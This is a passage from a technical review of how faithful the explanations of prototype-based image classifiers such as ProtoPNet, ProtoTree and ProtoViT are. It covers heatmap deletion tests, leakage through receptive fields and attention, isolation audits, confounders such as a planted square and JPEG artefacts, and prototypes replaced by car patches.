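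| Network and backbone | Dataset | Enlarged map | PRP | SmoothGrad times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG19 | CUB, cropped | 82 / 148 | 77 / 139 | 74 / 136 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | CUB, cropped | 78 / 142 | 62 / 121 | 74 / 132 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | Cars | 91 / 176 | 61 / 136 | 68 / 141 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | CUB | 196 / 190 | 153 / 130 | 181 / 164 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | Cars | 192 / 181 | 150 / 142 | 175 / 168 |

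The enlarged map had the worst score in every comparison. The scores appear to use the scale on which 200 means no effect. If so, masking the pixels that ProtoTree's own heatmap ranked highest left an average of 98 per cent of the similarity intact for its CUB prototypes. The scores differed much less for ProtoPNet on cropped birds. Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest that this is because the bird fills so much of a cropped picture that even a randomly chosen area is likely to include something important.

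Xu-Darme and colleagues then tested whether the networks relied on the background. CUB includes an outline of each bird, so they took the top 2 per cent of pixels in each heatmap and called a match irrelevant if less than 5 per cent of those pixels fell inside the outline. With the enlarged map, 35.4 per cent of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9 per cent of its matches in test images seemed to focus on background. With PRP, both figures fell to 0.5 per cent, and only one prototype still seemed to focus on background. They concluded that imprecise heatmaps create a false impression of background bias.

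The size of the correction depends on the method, since SmoothGrad times input gave 8.7 and 14.5 per cent for the same network. PRP's better result in the deletion test is a reason to prefer its figures. But after masking up to 2 per cent of the image by PRP's ranking, ProtoTree's prototypes still kept about 77 per cent of their similarity on average. Even if the highest-ranked pixels lie on the bird, some of the remaining similarity may come from outside it.

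ProtoPFaith's heatmaps for bird prototypes covered the head and body but also large parts of the background. Wolf and colleagues concluded that prototypes depend on most of the image, and conceded that their heatmaps are harder to interpret. If they are right, a better way of drawing heatmaps can show that a similarity score depends on distant pixels, but cannot make the score depend only on the pixels in a small box.

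### A planted yellow square

The standard heatmap can also hide a bias. Gautam and colleagues added a yellow square, resembling a sticky note, to every stop sign in a training set of traffic-sign photographs. The trained ProtoPNet recognised all the stop signs with the square but only about 6 per cent of those without it, so it had learned to rely on the square.

None of the ten standard heatmaps for the stop-sign prototypes clearly marked the square, though two seemed to cover part of it. Removing those two prototypes cut accuracy on signs with the square to 21.6 per cent. After the researchers refitted the class weights, that accuracy rose to 88.8 per cent, while accuracy on clean signs stayed at 38.2 per cent. So the other eight prototypes must also have carried information about the square. This evidence is strong because it doesn't depend on any heatmap being right.

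A second network was trained on data in which half of the stop signs had the square. PRP marked the square for all ten prototypes, some more strongly than others, whereas the standard heatmaps tended to mark the area around it. Two prototypes looked responsible in the standard heatmaps, but removing them left accuracy on signs with the square at 100 per cent.

### FunnyBirds and its removable parts

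Researchers can't remove a bird's beak from a real photograph without leaving a mask or a hole. Hesse and colleagues avoided this problem by creating FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated images of 50 invented species. It has 50,000 training images and 500 test images. Each species has a unique combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail, and the software can redraw the same scene with any part missing. The training data also includes birds with missing parts, so they are not a new kind of input for the network.

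Hesse and colleagues define a part's true importance as the drop in the class score when that part is removed. This assumes that each part contributes separately, which they acknowledge may not hold for the real model. To test an explanation, they add up the importance it assigns within each part, rank the parts by these totals, and compare the ranking with the true one using a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The correctness score, called single deletion, adds one to the correlation and halves the result. If the true order is beak, wings, tail, feet, eyes and the explanation gives wings, beak, eyes, tail, feet, the correlation is 0.6 and the score is 0.8. Random orders would score 0.5 on average.

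ProtoPNet scored 0.24, which corresponds to a correlation of −0.52 and would mean its explanations were worse than random guesses. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, later reported an error in the published code, and fixing it raised the score to 0.75.

They also objected that FunnyBirds judged ProtoPNet by its boxes but most other methods by their heatmaps. In one case the box covered almost the whole bird and gave the eyes an importance of 333, when the similarity map gave them none. They therefore tested the sum of the enlarged similarity maps, weighted by each prototype's class weight:

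| Test | Original | Error fixed, boxes | Error fixed, similarity maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights a set of parts sufficient for the species | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Keeping only the highlighted parts preserves the prediction | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Removing the highlighted parts changes the prediction | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Leaves unimportant parts unmarked | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Ranks parts by their true importance (single deletion) | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
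| Distinguishes the parts that support different species | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

The first three scores fall with similarity maps because large boxes include unimportant parts as well as important ones. More importantly, Hesse and colleagues had concluded that ProtoPNet had poor correctness, but its corrected score of 0.75 is higher than the 0.53 to 0.59 they reported for methods that rank the parts of an ordinary ResNet-50's input. ProtoPNet still scores poorly at distinguishing between species, where guessing would give 0.5.

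Later papers use the benchmark to compare new models with ProtoPNet. *SIC* (2025) reports that its model beats ProtoPNet on eight of nine measures, and *ProtoQuant* (2026) claims the best results among the prototype networks it tested. The size of a model's lead over ProtoPNet depends on whether the comparison uses ProtoPNet's original or corrected scores.

Hesse and colleagues also examined 1,000 of ProtoPNet's boxes in test images. Of these, 26.3 per cent touched none of the five parts, and 18.5 per cent contained four or five of them. Some boxes that missed every part may have marked the bird's plain body, which doesn't count as a part. Others marked only background, yet removing objects from the background almost never lowered the class score by 5 per cent or more. These results fit Xu-Darme and colleagues' finding that standard heatmaps exaggerate background bias.

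Enlarged similarity maps score 0.83 on FunnyBirds but do poorly in deletion tests, perhaps because FunnyBirds is a coarser test. It adds up the maps of all the prototypes for a species and checks only how five large parts rank in importance, so errors in individual maps can cancel out. The deletion tests test one prototype at a time and mask at most 2 per cent of the image. An enlarged map may therefore show correctly that the beak mattered more than the tail but be unreliable about which pixels produced a particular match.

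## How much of the score comes from outside the marked region

When a box marks a bird's head, some of the similarity score may come from the wing, the tail or the branch the bird sits on. Researchers call it leakage when an explanation attributes evidence to one region of the image but the evidence comes from other regions.

### Receptive fields and attention

In a convolutional network, leakage comes through each position's receptive field, which grows quickly with depth. A 3 by 3 filter covers 3 pixels across, a second one on top of it covers 5, and a third covers 7. Most networks also halve the grid several times. Each halving doubles the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions, so every later filter widens the field by twice as much.

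VGG16, a common backbone, has 13 layers of 3 by 3 filters and halves the grid five times. Each position in the final 7 by 7 grid can depend on a square 212 pixels wide, in a photograph only 224 pixels wide. The heatmap assigns that position a square 32 pixels wide.

In a vision transformer, leakage comes through attention. The network represents each patch of the image by a vector. In every layer, it replaces each patch's vector with a weighted average of all the patches' vectors, using weights that add up to 1. If the weights for a beak patch are 0.6 on itself and 0.4 on a wing patch, then, leaving aside the layer's other steps, its new vector is 60 per cent beak and 40 per cent wing. The network still stores that vector at the beak's position. Patches in opposite corners can exchange information in the first layer, so the receptive field doesn't grow gradually from layer to layer.

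### The argument that older networks match whole images

Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, argue that ProtoPNet and its successors mostly compare prototypes with the entire image. They calculated the exact receptive field of every position in a feature map and averaged the results. For most of the backbones used in earlier papers, the average field covers 100 per cent of the image, and the smallest average, for VGG19, is about 70 per cent. ProtoPNet draws its box around only the top 5 per cent of the heatmap, although the rest of the image can also contribute to the score.

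This argument is sound about what the design guarantees, because if a value can depend on every pixel, nothing in the architecture justifies drawing a box around a few of them. However, a receptive field shows only which pixels can affect a value, and a network could still rely almost entirely on the pixels beneath the matching position.

As a remedy, Carmichael and colleagues built PIXPNET, which uses shallower backbones or stops at an earlier layer to keep the receptive fields small. Its heatmap spreads each similarity value over the whole of its receptive field, and keeps the highest value where fields overlap. Every pixel that could have affected a match is therefore visible in the picture. They trained versions with different backbones on uncropped CUB photographs:

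| Backbone and last layer used | Average receptive field | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG11, fourth pooling layer | 8.3% | 72.9% |
| VGG13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 75.3% |
| VGG16, fourth pooling layer | 15.7% | 76.4% |
| VGG16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% |
| ResNeXt, third block | 100% | 81.8% |

The VGG13 version is 6.4 points less accurate than the ResNeXt version. VGG13 is shallower and also uses less of the image at a time, so some of the loss may come from the reduced depth.

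The paper describes PIXPNET as the only network of its kind that truly localises to object parts. That description fits the versions with small receptive fields, but the paper also applies it to the ResNeXt version, whose receptive field is the whole image. By the paper's argument against ProtoPNet, such a network doesn't localise to anything smaller.

An insertion test gives a rough idea of how much of the receptive field a network uses. For the VGG16 version, whose receptive field averages 52.5 per cent of the image, the similarity score regained its original value once the researchers had inserted 32 per cent of the original pixels into a random image. That is less than the whole receptive field, but more than six times the top 5 per cent. Inserting the pixels in a better order might have required fewer of them.

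### Altering the image outside the box

Sacha and colleagues test for leakage by changing the photograph. Their benchmark takes each test image in CUB and does the following:

1. Find the prototype with the highest similarity score in the image and draw its box, using the 90th percentile as the cut-off.
2. Calculate how each pixel outside the box affects that score, and change those pixels slightly in the direction that lowers it.
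3. Repeat this 40 times, changing no pixel value by more than 0.01 in one step or 0.4 in total.
4. Run the network on the altered image and compare the results.

The pixels inside the box stay exactly as they were. If the score came only from those pixels, it wouldn't change. Four measures record what does change:

location change = 1 − area(B ∩ B′) / area(B ∪ B′)

activation change = (g − g′) / g

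rank change = r′ − r

accuracy change = accuracy on the original images − accuracy on the altered images

B and B′ are the boxes before and after the alteration, and g and g′ are the corresponding similarity scores. The rank r is the number of prototypes from other species that score higher than the chosen one. It starts at zero because the chosen prototype has the highest score in the image, so the rank change is the number of those prototypes that score higher after the alteration. The benchmark averages the first three measures over all test images.

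Suppose a score of 4.0 falls to 1.0. The activation change is 3.0/4.0, or 0.75. If the box is 80 pixels square and moves 20 pixels to the right, the old and new boxes share 4,800 pixels and together cover 8,000, so the location change is 1 − 4,800/8,000, or 0.4. If 12 prototypes from other species now score above 1.0, and none scored above 4.0 before, the rank change is 12.

Sacha and colleagues also developed a training method to reduce leakage. It passes each image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the prototype's most active area blacked out, and penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. It also covers random rectangles in half of the training images with grey or noise. The second pass makes training about 40 per cent longer. The table gives the results for four networks with a ResNet-34 backbone, before and after this training:

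| Network | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% → 8.5% | 23.7% → 1.7% | 13.5 → 1.6 | 76.4% → 76.5% | 68.2% → 74.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% → 9.0% | 3.4% → 0.1% | 2.9 → 0.4 | 81.6% → 82.6% | 75.8% → 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% → 30.0% | 11.2% → 8.4% | 4.5 → 4.1 | 80.8% → 81.2% | 76.0% → 77.4% |
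| ProtoTree | 27.7% → 20.7% | 6.5% → 1.7% | 12.7 → 6.2 | 82.5% → 82.9% | 70.4% → 78.0% |

Before the extra training, every network lost accuracy when only the pixels outside one box changed. ProtoTree lost the most, 12.1 points, although its activation change was fairly small. After the training, leakage on this test fell sharply in three of the four networks, with no loss of ordinary accuracy, but barely fell in ProtoPool. (For TesNet after training, the paper lists an accuracy change of 1.9 points, but its two accuracies differ by only 1.1.)

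For ProtoPNet, the random rectangles alone reduced the activation change to 5.0 per cent, and the penalty alone, at its highest weight, reduced it to 2.9. But the altered images still lowered the network's accuracy by 6.8 points with the penalty alone, compared with 1.6 points with the rectangles alone. On Stanford Cars, the rectangles alone reduced the activation change only from 28.4 per cent to 28.3, while the rectangles and penalty together reduced it to 1.3 per cent.

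Activation change also depends on the backbone. It was 23.7 per cent for a standard ProtoPNet with ResNet-34, but 7.0 per cent when VGG16 replaced ResNet-34. Sacha and colleagues think the likely reason is VGG16's narrower receptive field, which fits Carmichael and colleagues' account.

These figures describe a worst case, because the alteration is an adversarial attack. Its small changes are calculated to mislead the network and don't occur in ordinary photographs. A large change in activation proves that the score can depend on pixels outside the box, but doesn't show how much it depended on them in the original photograph. A small change doesn't prove that the score is independent of those pixels, because the attack may have missed a more damaging alteration.

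The activation change is also a poor way to compare networks that measure similarity differently. ProtoPNet's logarithm is very steep for close matches. The woodpecker's head, with a squared distance of about 0.0014, scores 6.5. If an attack raised that distance to 0.01, the score would fall to 4.6, an activation change of 29 per cent. For vectors of length one, the same movement would lower the cosine similarity from 0.9993 to 0.995, a change of only 0.4 per cent. This difference in scale could partly explain TesNet's low activation change. When Sacha and colleagues removed the special terms from TesNet's training objective, its activation change stayed low, so they concluded that the similarity measure was probably responsible.

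Rank change doesn't have this problem, and TesNet does well on it too, so TesNet's advantage over ProtoPNet is probably not just due to scale. But rank change depends on how many prototypes could overtake the chosen one. ProtoPNet has 2,000 prototypes on CUB and ProtoPool has about 200, so ProtoPool's rank change of 4.5 is a larger share of its prototypes than ProtoPNet's 13.5.

Researchers still use the benchmark, but not always with the same terms. *ProtoQuant* keeps the original four measures but describes the altered pixels as background, although they include every part of the bird outside the box. Schlinge and colleagues separate changes in the picture from changes in the similarity map behind it, and rename the measures. PAC originally stood for the change in a prototype's highest score, but they use it for the change across the whole similarity map. They also use PLC for the movement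 of the map's highest value instead of the movement of the box. PAC or PLC figures from different papers may therefore measure different quantities.

### Encoding each region on its own

Tomczyk and colleagues developed a stricter test, the isolation audit, for classifiers built on vision transformers. They call an explanation region-faithful if the network computes the evidence for each region from that region alone. To measure how far a classifier is from this standard, they isolate each region that its explanation uses by passing only that region's patches through all the transformer's layers. This prevents attention from bringing in information from the rest of the image. They measure the trained classifier's accuracy under isolation, then retrain its last layers and classification step under the same conditions and measure accuracy again.

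Two further measures work on the pixels. Here the researchers replace parts of the photograph with its average colour, a blurred copy or noise, and record the evidence eₙ that the classifier credits to region n:

cross-part conflation = Σ |eₙ(only region n left) − eₙ(full image)| / Σ |eₙ(full image)|

retained evidence = Σ |eₙ(region n removed)| / Σ |eₙ(full image)|

Conflation measures how much a region's evidence changes when the rest of the image disappears. Retained evidence measures how much of it survives when the region itself disappears. Here is an invented example with three parts:

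| Part | Full image | Only this part left | Only this part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Wing | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Tail | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The evidence in the full image adds up to 10 points. When each part is shown alone, the head and the wing each lose 1 point and the tail loses nothing, so conflation is 2/10, or 20 per cent. When each part is removed in turn, the classifier still assigns 4, 3 and 1 points to the missing parts, so retained evidence is 8/10, or 80 per cent.

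The last test concerns the size of each part's contribution. Tomczyk and colleagues removed parts from 200 CUB test images and compared the actual effect on the decision with the contribution that each explanation had claimed for the part. They report the rank correlation between the two. The results for conflation and retained evidence below are for removal with the average colour:

| Classifier | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under isolation | After retraining | Conflation | Retained evidence | Rank correlation |
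|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 49.0% | 83.7% | 0.17 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% | 33.9% | 83.7% | 0.14 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 82.5% | 0.11 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% | 42.8% | 66.0% | 0.34 |
| Zhu and colleagues' model | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% | 20.7% | 85.6% | 0.23 |
| SOP | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% | 1.7% | 11.6% | 0.04 |
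| IsoPartFormer | 92.6% | – | 91.9% | 0.0% | 5.9% | 0.94 |

ProtoPNet uses a small vision transformer as its backbone here, so its row doesn't show how the convolutional original would perform. PDiscoFormer and the model by Zhu and colleagues both divide every image into the same set of parts. SOP already encodes groups of features separately, which explains why isolation reduces its performance so little.

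IsoPartFormer is the researchers' own classifier. It divides the bird into six parts and encodes each one in isolation. It also encodes each of the 15 pairs of parts, so that a combination such as a red head with a barred wing can count as separate evidence. The class score is the exact sum of the terms for the parts and the pairs. The 92.6 per cent in its row is for the same model with full attention.

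Most of the other classifiers lost a large share of their accuracy under isolation. ProtoPNet's accuracy roughly halved, and ProtoViT's fell almost to the 0.5 per cent expected from guessing among 200 species. Five of the six also kept 66 per cent or more of a part's evidence after the part was removed.

### How far to trust the audit

A network trained on complete images may fail on a dozen isolated patches just because the input is unfamiliar, which is also a problem with masking in a deletion test. Retraining under isolation is meant to address this, and it did in one case, when PDiscoFormer recovered 29 of the 33 points it had lost. Those 29 points can't have depended on information available only outside each part.

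But retraining doesn't show how much of the original classifier's score came from outside the marked region. The retrained network has different weights, so its accuracy shows what the design can achieve with isolated regions. The original may have relied on distant evidence even where local evidence would have been enough. Retraining also changes only the last layers, so ProtoPNet might recover more than 12 of the 40 points of accuracy it lost if its earlier layers could adapt too.

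The size of the regions makes a large difference. ProtoViT builds each prototype from a few small patches, which may show too little of a bird to identify it. When Tomczyk and colleagues gave ProtoViT the larger parts from IsoPartFormer, its accuracy under isolation rose from 0.7 to 44.8 per cent. They take this as proof that their procedure didn't cause the collapse. It also means that 0.7 per cent greatly understates ProtoViT's accuracy on isolated regions of a more useful size.

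ProtoViT's other results seem to contradict each other. Its conflation of 9.8 per cent suggests that a region's evidence hardly depends on the rest of the image, but its retained evidence of 82.5 per cent suggests that the evidence hardly depends on the region either. Both could be true if most of the evidence is the same for every image. Suppose a region adds 9 points to a class whatever the image contains, and 1 more point if the bird belongs to that class. Removing any part of the image can then change the evidence by at most 10 per cent, even though that 1 point decides the classification. If ProtoViT works this way, its low conflation does not show that it leaks little.

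Some of the retained evidence comes from the grey patch itself, which can still slightly resemble a prototype, rather than from leakage. IsoPartFormer can't draw on other parts, yet it retains 5.9 per cent of its evidence when the average colour replaces the part and 18.8 per cent when the replacement is a blurred copy, which preserves some of the part's colours. Subtracting a few points for this effect would still leave most of ProtoPNet's 83.7 per cent unexplained.

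IsoPartFormer's design also gives it an advantage in this comparison. Its conflation is zero by construction. Its rank correlation is high because removing a part removes that part's own term and alters only the pairs it belongs to, so the claimed contribution is already close to the effect of removal. This helps a user who wants to know what would happen without the head, but as a test result it mostly confirms that the design works as intended. A low correlation isn't always a sign of leakage. SOP's correlation is only 0.04, although it has almost no conflation and retains little evidence. SOP selects new groups of features for every image, so removing something may change the groups.

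Tomczyk and colleagues developed the test, chose how to apply it to competing models and built their own model to pass it. They took some care to make the comparison fair. They retrained each competitor with its own training settings or theirs, whichever worked better, and a smaller version of IsoPartFormer, similar in size to PDiscoFormer, reached 90.7 per cent. They also checked the isolation directly by replacing one part of a bird with the same part of another species. On the datasets with closely related classes, the swapped part pointed to the new class in 57 to 80 per cent of cases and to the old one in at most 0.5 per cent, while the terms for the other parts hardly changed.

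Even IsoPartFormer isn't fully local. It assigns patches to the bird's head using features computed from the whole image, and isolates them only afterward. The outline of a part and its share of the bird's area can therefore still depend on pixels elsewhere in the image.

### Training for accuracy can increase leakage

The clearest evidence about the cause of leakage comes from comparing versions of the same model, because these comparisons don't depend on how the audit treats competitors. Tomczyk and colleagues built IsoPartFormer up in stages and also trained a version with full attention:

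| Version | Accuracy | Conflation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone, full attention | 89.9% | 8.2% | 0.53 |
| Frozen backbone, isolated parts | 89.2% | 0.0% | 0.85 |
| Complete model, fine-tuned under isolation | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.90 |
| Complete model, fine-tuned with full attention | 92.6% | 20.4% | 0.31 |

The complete model's correlation is 0.90 here but 0.94 in the main comparison. Isolating the parts of a frozen backbone lowered accuracy by 0.7 points and made the claimed contributions much more reliable. Fine-tuning the last layers then improved accuracy both with isolation and with full attention, but with full attention it also raised conflation from 8.2 to 20.4 per cent and lowered the correlation to 0.31. The network learned to use evidence from the rest of the image because doing so improved its predictions and nothing in training discouraged it.

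Full attention scored only 0.7 points higher than the complete isolated model on CUB. Across CUB, Stanford Cars and a dataset of aircraft, the gain ranged from 0.7 to 3.2 points for the two sizes of IsoPartFormer. A designer who cared about faithful explanations might well accept the loss from isolation. It is much smaller than the 29 points that ProtoPNet still lacked after retraining, so most of ProtoPNet's loss probably comes from its design rather than from a lack of information in the parts of a bird.

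### Parts that contain the rest of the bird

The frozen backbone already had a conflation of 8.2 per cent before anyone trained it on birds. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) directly examines such pretrained backbones for leakage between parts of the same object, which tests of background bias would miss.

CUB lists attributes such as a black bill or a blue wing, and each attribute belongs to a particular part of the body. The researchers divided each bird into parts and averaged the backbone's features over the patches in each part. For every part, they trained a simple linear classifier to predict all the attributes, including those of other parts. If the head's features describe only the head, they should predict the colour of the bill much better than the wing's features do. Part specificity is the size of that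 advantage:

part specificity = average precision with the correct parts − average precision with the other parts

The formula gives the value for one body part, and the final score is the average over all body parts. If the head's features predict head attributes with a precision of 0.50, and features from elsewhere on the bird predict them with a precision of 0.48, the head's specificity is 0.02.

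A low value could come from natural correlations between body parts rather than leakage, since a bird with a black head often has black wings. Aniraj and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with each part's patches isolated from the others throughout the backbone. This removes leakage but keeps the natural correlations, so the difference between the two values indicates how much leakage there was.

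They tested seven backbones both ways. Average specificity on CUB was 0.027 with full attention and 0.056 with isolation. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrities' faces, it rose from 0.036 to 0.260. The paper describes these increases as about threefold and tenfold, but its own figures give averages of about twofold and sevenfold. The increase is probably smaller on CUB because the parts of a bird are correlated, so a good deal about the wing can be inferred even from an isolated head. On faces, knowing whether someone wears a hat is little help in predicting whether they are smiling.

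None of these backbones was a prototype network, and the experiment doesn't measure how much a classifier uses the leaked information. But a prototype network built on such a backbone would compare vectors from the head region that also contain information about the wings and tail. Its heatmap could mark the head in both photographs even if the match came from the wings.

The researchers also examined chest X-rays on which a radiologist had marked the affected area. They measured how often the part that most strongly predicted a disease overlapped with this area. For a backbone trained on X-rays, isolating the parts raised this rate from 53 to 62 per cent. They then trained a two-stage model, which first finds the parts and then encodes each one in isolation. It reached 76 per cent, compared with 58 for a single-stage model.

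Aniraj and colleagues credit isolation for this improvement, but another version of their two-stage model casts doubt on that, because it isolated the parts just as strictly and scored only 56 per cent. The successful version, unlike this one, could enlarge its parts during training, and it learned parts that covered both lungs. Any overlap counts as a success on this measure, so larger parts are more likely to succeed whether or not information leaks in from outside them.

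Isolation had little effect on predicting the attributes of birds, where the two-stage model's average precision was 34.2 per cent, against 34.7 for the single-stage model. The drop was larger on faces, where precision fell from 72.0 to 63.5 per cent, and on X-rays, where a different measure of accuracy fell from 87.6 to 81.0. The two-stage model also took about twice as long to process an image. When Aniraj and colleagues added the two stages' predictions together, the combined model outperformed the single-stage one on all three datasets. They present this as a way to have both accuracy and local reasoning. However, the first stage still draws on the whole image, so an explanation based on the isolated parts covers only one of the two predictions being added.

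## Whether what the model finds similar looks similar to a person

An explanation could mislead even if the similarity score came entirely from the marked region. A prototype of a bird's head might match the head in a new photograph because both have a fine speckle that most people overlook. Someone comparing the two pictures would probably attribute the match to the shape of the beak. A better heatmap wouldn't correct this mistake, because the marked region is already in the right place.

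Researchers use the term "semantic gap" for the mismatch between distance in feature space and how similar things look to a person. Two patches with nearly identical vectors can look different, and two that look alike can have vectors far apart. Chen and colleagues intended training to gather important patches around "semantically similar prototypes", but the training objective doesn't enforce this.

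In *This Looks Like That… Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues argue that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if two patches get a high similarity score exactly when a person finds them similar, and for the same reasons. Otherwise users would have to interpret the underlying vectors, which come from an ordinary convolutional network.

Measuring the gap directly requires a way to judge how alike two pictures look. People can rate pairs of pictures, but researchers also use automatic measures. In *Engram Memory Network*, Kim and Ha (2026) use two of these, LPIPS and DISTS, to compare each input with the whole training images that their network retrieves as its explanation. They report an average 17 per cent improvement in visual similarity over ProtoPFormer. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) criticises existing measures of this kind for giving only a crude overall score. Its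 example is two cars with similar colours but different roofs, facing different ways. An overall score for that pair wouldn't show which of these properties a network had used.

### Crafted noise and JPEG compression

Hoffmann and colleagues first tried to make prototypes match places that look nothing like them, for example to make a head prototype match a bird's stomach. They took a correctly classified CUB photograph and one of its strongest prototypes, then chose a different position in the feature map as the target. Over 40 steps, they adjusted the pixels relevant to the two positions so that similarity to the prototype rose at the target and fell at the original position. They limited the change in each pixel value to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice.

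They tried this on the five strongest prototypes in each of 200 photographs. A photograph counted as a success if at least one of the five matched the target more strongly than its original position. The success rate was 99.5 per cent with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0 per cent with ResNet-34. Because one prototype in five was enough, as few as 19 per cent of the prototypes may have moved with ResNet-34. In the examples they show, the network still named the right species, so a user could not tell from the prediction that the explanation had become absurd.

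Like Sacha and colleagues' benchmark, this is an attack, so it shows only that a patch can look like a stomach but have the vector of a head. Huang and colleagues' stability score measures a related weakness, whether prototypes still match the same labelled parts after noise is added. Adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images to the training data, reduced the attack's success rates to 34.0 and 27.0 per cent. It also lowered accuracy by about 20 points with both backbones, which few developers would accept.

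The second experiment is closer to ordinary use and involves JPEG compression, which saves space by discarding fine detail and leaves faint marks in the picture. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 species at random, compressed their photographs to 20 per cent quality, and trained ProtoPNet on these together with the uncompressed photographs of the other species. They tested it once with the same 100 species compressed and once with the original photographs. They also trained a second version on images that each had a 50 per cent chance of being compressed, whatever the species.

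| Backbone | Normal training, original photographs | 100 species compressed in training: compressed test / original test | Random compression in training: compressed test / original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 80.2% / 44.8% | 74.7% / 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.6% | 82.1% / 46.1% | 76.6% / 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 76.4% | 81.1% / 49.6% | 74.6% / 76.3% |

Photographs of the other 100 species were the same in both tests, so the whole drop in accuracy came from the compressed species. If the two halves had about the same number of test images, accuracy on the compressed half fell by roughly 63 to 72 points. The compression marks had become a confounder. They also made the task easier, because a network that detects them can rule out half the species. Accuracy on the compressed test was 2.6 to 4.7 points higher than after normal training.

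Similarity scores also fell sharply when the original photographs replaced the compressed ones, and different prototypes became the strongest. Hoffmann and colleagues show this with examples and don't report an average. In those examples, the explanation for a compressed photograph looks sensible, with a patch of the bird beside a similar patch from the training set, but it doesn't show that the match depends on compression.

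Something similar could happen if one hospital supplied most of the images of a disease and used a different scanner, though a perfect link between compression and class is an extreme case. Random compression brought the two test accuracies within two points of each other and kept accuracy on original photographs within two points of that from normal training. The remedy therefore has little effect on accuracy, but developers have to know which artefact to vary.

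### Finding the property behind a match

A user who suspects a misleading match could change one visual property of the photograph and see whether the similarity score falls. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, automated this for five properties:

| Property | Change to the photograph |
|---|---|
| Hue | Shift the hue of every pixel |
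| Contrast | Blend the photograph with its average grey value |
| Saturation | Blend it with a grey copy of itself |
| Shape | Warp it along a sine wave in both directions |
| Texture | Smooth fine patterns with a denoising filter |

The local importance of a property is the fall in similarity for one image, with the position in the feature map held fixed. The global importance is an average over the training images, weighted by their original similarity:

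local importance = g − ĝ

global importance = Σ (g − ĝ) · g / Σ g

Here g is the similarity score before the change and ĝ the score after it. If changing the hue lowers one image's score from 5 to 3 and another's from 1 to 0.9, the local importances are 2 and 0.1, and the global importance is (2 × 5 + 0.1 × 1)/6, or about 1.7. An unweighted average would be 1.05. Weighting by g reduces the influence of images that probably don't contain the part, whose scores no change could lower much.

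To make the five properties comparable, Nauta and colleagues tuned the changes so that each moved the training images by the same average distance in feature space. They also kept the changes small so that the altered images would stay close to the training data.

They applied the method to a ProtoPNet trained on CUB. One prototype shows a green patch of a spotted catbird, and it matched a patch of a different colour from another species. Texture, contrast and shape accounted for the match, while hue was unimportant, so the prototype seems to represent the dotted pattern. For another prototype, which shows red webbed feet, hue mattered most, and the strongest matches in other species were also red feet. A third appears to show a red eye, but its strongest matches included black-eyed birds with light and dark stripes around the eye.

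The importance of hue, shape and texture varied widely across all 2,000 prototypes, while contrast and saturation had only a moderate influence. Four white pelican prototypes looked alike, but one depended mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture. A single prototype can also match different photographs for different reasons, so its global importance scores may not explain a particular decision.

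These scores describe the network more directly than a person's guess does, but the evidence that they are right is thin. Nauta and colleagues had no correct answers to compare the scores with and ran no user study, so they relied on inspecting the strongest matches. They report no significant difference between global scores calculated from the training and test images, but their p-values are far below 0.05, which would normally indicate a difference. The properties also overlap, because denoising an image can slightly alter its shapes.

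Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024) point out in *LucidPPN* that a high score for hue doesn't show the user which hue mattered, so they separate colour from shape and texture inside the network instead. One branch receives a grey version of the photograph and scores shape and texture. The other processes each pixel of a shrunken colour copy separately, so it can respond to colour but not to outlines. The network multiplies the two scores at every position. A head that scores 0.9 for shape and texture but 0.2 for colour gets 0.18, and the user can see that colour lowered the score.

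This division is part of the calculation, so it doesn't depend on how someone chose to alter the image. It is still incomplete, because shape and texture share a branch. That branch can also distinguish a white head from a black one, since a grey photograph preserves brightness.

### Birds classified by their resemblance to cars

A more drastic test of the displayed patches is to replace them with pictures of something else. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, did this with ProtoViT. After training it on CUB, they searched Stanford Cars for the patches whose vectors were closest to each prototype, put those vectors in the prototype's place and fine-tuned the model. They also tried it with photographs of 13 bird species that they had not found in CUB. The table gives the accuracy on CUB, averaged over five runs:

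| Backbone | Original prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

Recognising birds by their resemblance to cars lowered accuracy by only 1.5 and 2.5 points with the two larger backbones. In one explanation, a least auklet's eye matched a car headlight with a score of 3.23 out of 4. Other prototypes seemed to pair black wings with black car doors, or an orange part of a bird with an orange part of a car.

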